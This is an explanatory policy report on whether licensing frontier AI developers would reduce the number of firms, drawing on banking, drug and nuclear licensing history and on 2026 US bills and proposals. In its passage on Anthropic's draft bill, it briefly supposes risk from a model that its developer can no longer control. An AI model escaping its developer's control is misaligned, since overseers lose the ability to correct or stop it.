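Officials responsible for an industry's growth may hesitate to slow it down, which is a reason to separate promotion from regulation. The American nuclear industry is a weak test of whether separation has any effect, because it happened only once, in 1974, when safety rules were already getting stricter and reactor orders were collapsing. The split may have improved safety decisions, but there is no sign that it made entry easier.

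Published criteria help only if they leave officials little room for judgement. The need test for banks had published criteria, yet Saxon and his predecessors reached very different decisions under them. The criteria for generic drugs leave less room for judgement. The test, equivalence to the original drug, is well defined, so a company's reputation matters much less. Mulligan (2022) found that after the government eased the rules for generic makers in 2017, more firms entered and prices fell, but that is evidence for lower barriers in general, not for published criteria in particular.

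Carpenter's model gives another reason to expect clear tests to help newcomers. In the example above, the unknown company was five months behind. If better trials halve σ², so that each year of testing reveals twice as much, the gap shrinks to two and a half months. The regulator then relies more on what it learns about the drug and less on what it already knew about the company.

Deadlines can speed up licensing decisions without making them fairer. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to target review times. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues found that the Act did not change the advantage of early entrants. Deadlines may also reduce safety. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then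 had more safety problems later. Deadlines may still help a small company that is short of money more than a large one, but these studies did not measure that.

Letting applicants choose between several authorities has the most evidence as a way to keep entry open. Saxon's charters and the early competition between state and federal bank regulators both support this. But if applicants need every authority's consent, as new state banks that wanted deposit insurance did after 1935, having several authorities makes entry harder, because incumbents have to persuade only one to refuse.

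Competition between authorities can also weaken safety standards, because an authority that wants more firms to supervise has a reason to accept weak ones. Eight states, including Kansas, set up deposit insurance in the early twentieth century. Their state banks generally held less capital afterwards, and all eight schemes failed in the 1920s. North Dakota's fund alone had a $14 million deficit by 1929. Farming was in trouble at the time, so competition for banks was not the only cause.

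## Proposals to license frontier AI developers

In December 2026, no American law required a company to get a licence before training a frontier AI model or releasing one in the United States. Congress was considering several related bills but had passed none. Most would require developers to publish safety plans and give outside assessors access, while a few would have the government examine a model before its release.

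### What the government can already do

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The order covers models above a certain level of cyber capability and prohibits reading it as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

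Export law may have come closer to licensing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos and Fable. The rule also applied to foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it could not quickly exclude only foreigners, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Mills writes for a small news site, so the account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the government could in effect take a model off the market without an AI licensing law.

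### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act is the 2026 bill closest to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

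Like drug approval, this would license a product rather than a company. It is a fitness test, because the number of similar models already on the market would not affect the decision. A developer could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the NSA could in effect refuse a model by recommending something the developer cannot do.

But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law worked much the same way until Congress removed automatic approval in 1962.

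Josh Gottheimer said in a June statement that the voluntary approach "lacks real teeth" (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give a similar job to the Department of Energy. Testing would be mandatory for developers whose training computation exceeds a set threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

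The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Unlike a licensing requirement, the Act would let developers start without permission.

### Licensing the assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license the organisations that assess the largest developers. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The bill would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties would depend on their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

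| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

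To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for judging developers. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the assessor had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Licensing would depend on the assessor's fitness, with no limit on the number of assessors.

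A less noticed clause comes closer to licensing developers. Under it, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee that covers the cost of running the register. This is an entry licence in form, but the developer has to disclose only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives Commerce no grounds for refusing the statement.

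According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Lori Trahan, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk could not block the model but would have to report the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

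The standard leaves assessors some room for judgement. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If similar models were already available, an assessor might decide that another would add little benefit and therefore hold it to a stricter standard. This would introduce something like a need test, although the definition does not require one.

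The bill would require Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years and would let it raise them but not lower them. Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed the group of developers that need a licensed assessor. Their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included every frontier model developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The July threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times as much, and comes with a spending requirement.

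The bill may change again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress starts in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

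### Proposals from the developers

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that its developer can no longer control. Commerce would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

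Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed an agency modelled on aviation regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each aircraft design and separately certifies airlines. An agency that closely copied it would license both models and developers. It would judge them on fitness, unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once used a different test to keep new airlines out.

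Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI company DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American securities brokers. FINRA admits firms as members and does not approve each product they sell. A close copy would therefore license developers, and the industry would help run it.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Test | Who can refuse or stop a model |
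|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | Each covered model | Fitness | The NSA, through its recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Assessors (large developers only register) | Fitness, for assessors | Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Nothing (evaluators register) | None for developers | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Aviation-style agency | Models and developers, if it copied aviation | Fitness | The agency |
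| FINRA-style body | Developers, if it copied FINRA | Fitness | The body, subject to government oversight |

None of these proposals includes a need test like the one for American banks after 1935.

### How many companies each proposal would cover

Developers rarely publish how much computation they use. One way to estimate who has passed 10²⁶ operations is to work out what that much training costs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

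That is far below the spending of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies the June draft would audit. Meta very probably belongs on the list too. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have enough money, but it is less clear whether each has trained its own model above the threshold. Perhaps four Chinese developers have also passed it, and the FRONTIER Act would cover them if they do business in the United States. That makes five to twelve companies.

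| Rule | Threshold | Companies today (rough estimate) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | 2–5 | Only the most capable models, and taking part is voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce regulations, assumed here to use 10²⁶ operations | 5–12 | All the companies above |
| FRONTIER Act, all tiers | 10²⁶ operations | 5–12 | All the companies above |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Also $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending in 36 months | 5–10 | Leaves out one or two Chinese developers with smaller budgets |
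| FRONTIER Act, very large | Also $5 billion revenue and $10 billion spending in 36 months | 4–8 | The American companies, if they pass 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Very large models, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | 5–10 | Similar to the large tier |

The lower end for the very large tier allows for one of the five most likely companies spending too little to qualify. The bill's definition counts the costs of developing, training, securing and evaluating AI. It does not mention the cost of running models for customers, which is a large part of what these companies spend.

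Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act could cover similar numbers of developers but different ones. Suppose a laboratory has trained a very large model, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Anthropic's framework would cover it because of its research spending. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier, because the large tier also requires revenue. Another laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million would be in the FRONTIER Act's large tier after three years but would meet neither financial test in Anthropic's framework.

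The estimate for the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier could be much too low. The bill counts the computation used in a model's original training and in any later modification. If a company adapts an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) that is already above 10²⁶ operations, it is arguably unclear whether that company has "trained" a frontier model. If it has, the lowest tier could include hundreds of companies, although its duties are light.

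### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation, the Food and Drug Administration's approach, as a system in which the government requires experiments and makes a product's licence depend at least partly on the results. They find that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI badly in several ways.

One difficulty is defining the product. Every pill of an approved drug is the same, but developers keep adjusting a model after its release, and users can connect it to new tools. The American AI Security Act deals with this by requiring another review after a "substantial" modification. Defining that term too broadly would send routine updates back to the NSA, but defining it too narrowly would let a developer add dangerous capabilities after the review.

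The harms from frontier AI are also deeply uncertain. A drug trial measures how often certain outcomes occur in a group of patients, but nobody has a complete list of the harms a frontier model could cause, let alone their probabilities. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, each year of trials narrows the regulator's uncertainty. That model would not apply to frontier AI in a simple way, because more testing might reveal new dangers without making the remaining ones easier to estimate.

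Someone could also use an AI model to attack people who have never used it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. A drug, by contrast, mostly harms the patients who take it, and its manufacturer can recall it.

Finally, several companies may share responsibility for one AI system. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a service. Licensing only the first company may not address risks that the other two create, but licensing all three would cover far more companies than the bills in Congress are meant to cover.

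Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could eventually work, and suggest that governments can learn from other kinds of AI regulation while testing methods improve. The FRONTIER Act is closer to that approach than the American AI Security Act is, because its assessors would gain experience before anyone relied on their findings to approve a model.

### Licences with thousands or hundreds of holders

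A country can require firms to get official permission and still have many firms, as the United States does in securities trading. A firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and generally has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which checks the firm's capital, staff, business plan and supervision. FINRA does not limit the number of members, and a firm it rejects can appeal to the SEC.

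Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and then register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The assessment is also a fitness test, though much of it concerns political and other prohibited content. The figures below come from FINRA's statistics and the Chinese regulator's announcements.

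| FINRA member firms | | Generative AI services registered in China | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 5,000 | End of 2023 | 64 |
| 2010 | about 4,600 | March 2024 | 117 |
| 2015 | about 3,900 | End of 2024 | 302 |
| 2023 | about 3,300 | March 2025 | 346 |

The number of FINRA members fell by about a third in 16 years. Compliance costs may have contributed, but so may the financial crisis, mergers and the collapse of trading commissions. The number of registered Chinese services rose more than fivefold in 15 months, while demand for them boomed. We have no comparison without licensing in either case, so we can't tell how many firms or services there would have been without it.

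Neither system licenses anything as expensive as a frontier model. About nine in ten FINRA members are small firms, with 150 or fewer registered representatives. The Chinese figures count services, not companies, and many of the services are chatbots or specialised tools that need far less computation than a frontier model. These examples suggest that licensing does not always leave only a few firms, but they are weak evidence about frontier AI, which already has only a few developers.

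### Would the bills entrench large laboratories?

Critics fear that a law written with the largest laboratories in mind will protect those laboratories. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could do "the work a ban would have done". It compares AI to a bridge-building industry in which only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. It also cites a *Washington Examiner* report that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act.

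Supporters answer that small companies are exempt. In a statement from the Office of Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not startups. He adds that smaller innovators could spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, expects competing assessors to improve their methods because the government could revoke their licences.

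The supporters are right about who is covered today. The newsletter itself accepts that a small laboratory would not need a licensed assessor. Its concern is the market for assessors, which doesn't exist yet. The bill's drafters seem to have shared that concern, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report on the market every year. It would also give the first developers a full year to hire an assessor after Commerce licenses one with room for a client.

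A company that enters the top tier later would have only 90 days. If every assessor was fully booked, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Six months at the maximum would cost about $180 million, or 1.8% of the $10 billion the company must already have spent to be in the tier. This would be a real disadvantage against rivals that already have an assessor, but the company would already be very large.

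The exemption protects a developer only while it is small, so it doesn't address the objection that the rules could make it harder to grow into a rival of the largest laboratories. Whether the added cost would stop a developer from doing so depends on how it compares with the cost of training.

Some evidence suggests that large developers are shaping these bills for their own benefit. Anthropic has written a draft, and OpenAI reportedly backs parts of another. But not all large developers have welcomed regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. A large company's support is poor evidence of capture by itself, because safety advocates support outside audits too.

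The thresholds put the heaviest duties on the companies that supposedly wrote the rules to keep others out, so they do not look like a favour to incumbents. A law meant to block newcomers would more likely apply to all developers and set a standard that only the incumbents already meet.

Two other provisions are easier to explain by the developers' self-interest. Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would both override some state laws and leave the federal government only one route to halt a model because of catastrophic risk. Those provisions would benefit every covered developer, including a new one. If the industry has influenced the bills, it may have done so mainly to limit how strictly the government can regulate it, which would not reduce the number of firms.

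## Which effects would carry over to frontier AI

Officials rationed bank charters, and the requirement to prove efficacy made each new drug more expensive. In nuclear power, a lack of orders did more than licensing to keep the number of firms small. Which of these effects would appear in frontier AI depends on what the law requires and how the economics of training a model differ from those of the older industries.

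### Rationing

Rationing would carry over to frontier AI only if a law included a need test or a cap on the number of licences. None of the American bills includes either, although a requirement to weigh a model's benefits could work a little like a need test.

Some international proposals would cap the size of training runs rather than the number of firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements between countries. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations depending on the proposal. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

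A cap on the size of training runs could increase the number of developers at the frontier, as limits on branching increased the number of banks. By the previous section's estimate, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. If 10²⁵ were the legal maximum, any company with $14 million for computing could match the largest run of the richest laboratory.

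### Fixed cost

In the free-entry example with (a − c)/√b = 10, the market supports nine firms when F = 1. If a licence adds 1% to F, the formula gives 8.95 firms. If it adds 10%, the formula gives 8.5, and if it doubles F, about 6. (Strictly, even the 1% would make the ninth firm unprofitable, but only because the example starts at exactly nine.)

The size of the developer determines whether a licence would cost closer to 1% or to 100% of its other spending. No American developer has needed such a licence, so its cost is unknown. If a developer employed 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each and spent the same total on outside assessors and tests, it would spend $100 million a year, or $300 million over the three years that the FRONTIER Act uses to measure spending. The table sets a developer's other spending over those three years at F = 1 and assumes that all firms are the same size.

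| AI spending over three years | Added by the licence | Firms in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3% | 8.9 |
| $1 billion | 30% | 7.8 |
| $300 million | 100% | 6.1 |

The top row is the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for its heaviest duties, and the leading laboratories probably spend more. Even if compliance cost ten times as much as assumed, it would add only 30% to the costs of a developer in that row. A rule that cost every developer the same amount would be a serious obstacle for the developer in the bottom row, so it matters that the bills reserve their most expensive duties for large companies.

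Meeting the conditions of a strict licence could cost much more than staff and tests. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests conditions such as secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can access a model's weights, tests during training and monitoring after release. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could be very expensive. But laboratories have their own reasons to protect their models, so they would spend part of this money even without a licence.

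The effect also depends on who has to hold the licence. Smith describes a system in which Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI, which trained its models there, would need separate licences to train a model and to release it. A data-centre owner could spread its licensing cost over all the developers that rent from it, much as a reactor maker spreads the cost of a design approval over its customers. For a small developer, part of the fixed cost F would then become a running cost c, which it pays only for the computing it uses. But if few data centres get a licence, their owners could charge more.

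### Delay

A review of 30 to 60 days is short compared with the eight years it took to develop a drug in the early 1970s, but AI models become outdated much faster than drugs. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A 60-day review of a closed model would halve that lead if the open-weight developer did not have to wait too.

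The lead varies with the date and the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at about three months for October 2025 and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says the lead has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. It adds that such comparisons are incomplete because they test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. By these estimates, 60 days is between 30% and 70% of the lead.

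Delay doesn't necessarily reduce the number of firms. If every developer waits equally long, their ranking stays the same. But if foreign open-weight developers avoid the review, American developers lose part of their lead. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because some developers train their models on a stronger model's answers, and delaying that model's release would slow them down too.

The same delay hurts a newcomer more than an incumbent. The incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review, while a newcomer with its first model has nothing to sell. A newcomer that spends $1 billion a year would spend about $160 million during a 60-day review.

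The American AI Security Act lets developers go ahead if the authority misses a deadline. Without such a rule, the wait for approval would depend on how many qualified people the authority can hire. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the European unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030. Mark and Scher (2025) also warn in *Governing AI R&D* that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI. A delay as long as the one for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor would span several generations of models.

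### Incumbent influence

Incumbents benefit most from a test that leaves officials room for judgement, and any current test of frontier AI would leave them a lot of room. Smith thinks the science of evaluating AI is in its infancy and points out that most of the expertise is in industry and academia. Officials would have to ask the large laboratories what makes a good test, and the laboratories could recommend tests that suit their own models and methods.

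This could reduce the number of firms only if the laboratories cared more about keeping out rivals than about light rules for themselves. Small developers could also have political influence, as small banks did.

### Why the frontier may stay concentrated without a licence

Some industries have only a few large firms even when their market becomes enormous. The economist John Sutton argued that this happens when firms compete by spending on quality, for example through research. A larger market makes better quality more profitable, so existing firms spend more, and a newcomer has to match them. Sutton reviewed the theory and evidence in a handbook chapter, *Market structure: Theory and evidence* (2007).

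A simple version of his model shows how this works. Suppose buyers spend a total of S, and each of N equal firms earns S/N² before its fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 1, a market of 100 supports ten firms and a market of 400 supports 20. Now let each firm choose its quality u, at a cost of u^β instead of 1. The larger β is, the faster the cost rises with quality. A firm with better quality takes customers from the others, so all of them raise their spending until a further improvement would cost more than it earns. Together with free entry, this gives

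(N − 1)² / N = β/2

The formula no longer includes market size, S. If β = 6, doubling quality multiplies its cost by 64, and the formula gives 4.8, so the market supports four firms whether buyers spend 100 or 400. When buyers spend four times as much, each firm spends four times as much on quality.

A licence with a fixed cost would matter less as the market in such an industry grew, because the cost would be a smaller share of each firm's spending.

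The history of AI training fits this argument fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest training run has roughly tripled each year, and revenue had recently grown at a similar pace. The number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's computation grew by only about 11% a year from 2010, and the median count over the period was three. There were at most as many developers as models.

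Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. But much of this money pays for running models for customers, and Sutton's argument applies only to spending that improves quality. It may become possible to separate these two kinds of spending, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five of the top developers divide their computing between research, training and serving customers.

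Sutton's argument also requires that more spending keeps improving quality. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that models with more training computation scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a given proportional increase in computation was associated with less than half as much improvement among the major developers' larger models as among their smaller ones (0.47 against 1.10). If quality is becoming more expensive to improve, β is rising and the market has room for more firms. MMLU-Pro is only one test, though, and customers may pay a lot for improvements that barely change the score.

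A bigger problem for the argument is that spending on quality does less to keep out rivals if they can cheaply match that quality a few months later. Epoch AI's index of general capability gives Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 148, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Moonshot released its model less than six months after GPT-5 and used about one-eleventh of the computation, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

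The risk of entering also depends on how much money a firm would lose if it failed. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic models, defines the sunk cost of entry as the entry cost minus whatever a firm can recover when it leaves. A laboratory can sell or rent out its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on training a model that nobody wants any more. It therefore risks less than its total investment.

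Sutton's argument seems to fit the leading AI developers better than those a few months behind. Abolishing a licence would probably add few firms at the front, because the cost of competing there would remain.

### How a compute threshold comes to cover more developers

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year because computation becomes cheaper and budgets grow. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $140 million today will cost $34 million in four years. If the licence still costs $100 million a year, it will by then cost more than the run. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold on models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

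Better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, which can bring more developers over the threshold. But they also let developers match today's best models with less computation. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A fixed threshold can therefore apply to more and more developers while missing some of the capabilities it was meant to cover.

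The number of AI models trained with more than 10²³ operations has grown quickly. Epoch AI counted two in 2020, more than 40 released in 2023 alone, and at least 324 in total by May 2025. Its projections from the same month suggest that the number above 10²⁶ operations will also grow quickly.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ by early 2027 | Above 10²⁶ by 2030 | Models with over 10% of the largest run's computation in 2030 |
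|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 56 |

If the median count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it doubles each year and reaches about 60 at the start of 2028.

Actual counts are too incomplete to test these projections properly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers. It estimated that only two of these models exceeded 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The median projection for that threshold was ten models by 2026. Developers have since published so little that Epoch AI's table from May 2026 has no computation figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. European law requires the European Commission to publish a list of models that pose systemic risks, which would give a rough official count of models above 10²⁵ operations.

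The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models if the leading laboratories keep releasing several each. The 33 models in 2025 averaged 2.75 per developer. At that ratio, 60 models in early 2028 would come from about 22 developers. The two numbers could be far apart, since the conservative scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep up with the largest investments but still projects 61 models above 10²⁶ by 2030.

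Raising the threshold exempts developers behind the frontier, but it has to rise quickly to keep doing so. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about 21-fold in two years. The FRONTIER Act allows up to two years between reviews. If a review set the threshold equal to the largest run, two years later it would be only about 5% of the largest run.

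One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a rule applied only to models trained with more than 10% of the computation used in the largest training run, it would cover about 11 new models in 2030 in the median scenario. The drawback for safety is that developers would stop needing a licence for capabilities that, two or three years earlier, had seemed dangerous enough to require one.

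Another option is to apply the rule to companies instead of models, as Ball recommends. A threshold on a company's total spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would not apply to a small developer just because computation had become cheaper. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system modelled on banking rules, with the heaviest duties for laboratories whose failure would affect the whole sector. The system would multiply a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, both relative to the leading systems. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that had half the autonomy of the leading systems and a tenth of their reach would score 5 × 10²⁴. Small and open-source projects would avoid most of the burden.

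### Foreign developers and open-weight models

An American licence would not directly control developers that neither work nor sell in the United States. Five of the 12 developers in Epoch AI's 2025 list are foreign: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

Some of the strongest foreign developers may also be below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The previous section's guess of four Chinese developers above the threshold may therefore be too high, unless their newer models used far more computation.

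Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newer open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If a licence made American models expensive or delayed their release, some customers could switch to foreign models like these. The world might then have the same number of developers, but fewer American ones.

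A government can keep an unapproved drug or reactor out of its market much more easily than an unapproved model.

| | Can others copy it cheaply? | Can it cross a border unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Often, but pharmacies need an approved version | In small amounts |
| Reactor | No | No |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI chips | No | In small numbers, but a large cluster needs thousands |

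Authorities could still stop an unlicensed company from openly selling a model to large customers.

Chips are easier to control, and Mark and Scher compare them to the fissile material used in nuclear weapons. Three of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would require a licence or monitoring for clusters above a certain processing speed, with thresholds ranging from 16 Nvidia H100 chips to the equivalent of about 1,000. Many universities and small companies have clusters of that size, so a licence on chips could affect far more organisations than a licence on frontier models. If the cost were high, it would also have a greater effect on the number of developers.

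A domestic licence could be especially hard on American developers that publish their models' weights. Smith suggests that licence holders might have to monitor how people use their models. Ball points out that this is often infeasible for an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards. A licence with such conditions could amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models, even for developers with plenty of money.

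Small firms can take part in AI without training a frontier model. They can build a service on an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A start-up could also develop a better training method and sell it to a large laboratory, much as small drug companies sell drugs that are still in development. A licensing requirement for frontier developers would not apply to these firms unless it counted adapting a model as training one. But if it made open-weight models scarce, firms that rely on them would have fewer suppliers.

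### Fewer firms, fewer training runs or fewer releases

Fewer developers doesn't necessarily mean fewer models, because one developer can make several. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's 2025 list, Google made six and Anthropic made five. Suppose ten developers each do three large training runs a year, and a licensing requirement drives out five of them. If the remaining five take over the customers of those that left and do five runs each, the total number of runs falls by only a sixth, from 30 to 25.

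A licence for each model could have the opposite effect. The same developers might stay in business but save up their improvements for fewer, larger releases to avoid repeated reviews. The number of releases that need approval could also be much higher than Epoch AI projects, because it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model on the grounds that DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

Mark and Scher distinguish between approval to train a model, to publish its weights and to let customers use it over the internet. Only the first directly limits the number of training runs. If a developer needs permission only to release a model, it can still train as many models as it likes and use them internally. Smith warns that this would leave some risks uncovered, since a foreign government could steal a dangerous model before its release.

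### The case that licensing would concentrate the field

A cheap licence could become expensive later, as drug approval did after 1962. An AI law that originally required only a short review could expand in the same way after an accident, adding expensive security and monitoring requirements.

If the compute threshold stayed fixed, those duties would apply to companies with a small fraction of today's frontier budgets. Newcomers would lose weeks of sales in a market where a lead lasts only months, while incumbents could keep selling older models. Officials would rely on the large laboratories to design the tests. Smith accepts that overly complex or broad rules could keep a handful of powerful companies dominant, but he thinks well-designed licensing may be effective.

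Open-weight developers would be the most vulnerable to licensing, because some could not meet the conditions however much they spent. They are also among the most likely challengers to the largest laboratories. When there are only about five leading developers, losing one reduces their number by about 20%.

### The case that it would not

Training and research cost a company near the frontier so much that a licence would add only a few per cent to F. Even this small effect could disappear if customers trusted licensed models more. In the free-entry example, raising (a − c)/√b from 10 to 10.15 would offset a 3% increase in F.

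The American bills also set no limit on the number of developers and impose their most expensive duties only on large companies. Sutton's argument suggests that the frontier would have few firms anyway, as it does now without licensing. Behind the frontier, foreign and open-weight developers would still put pressure on prices.

Europe offers some early evidence. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice. But developers don't need permission to start, and the list of signatories doesn't include companies that gave up or never tried.

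### Where the two cases disagree

The main factual disagreement is about how much a licence would cost compared with training. If both sides accepted the 3% figure for leading laboratories, they would have little reason to disagree about the immediate effect, but they would still disagree about what happens if the duties grow or computation becomes much cheaper. The outcome depends partly on whether governments raise the threshold as fast as the largest training runs grow.

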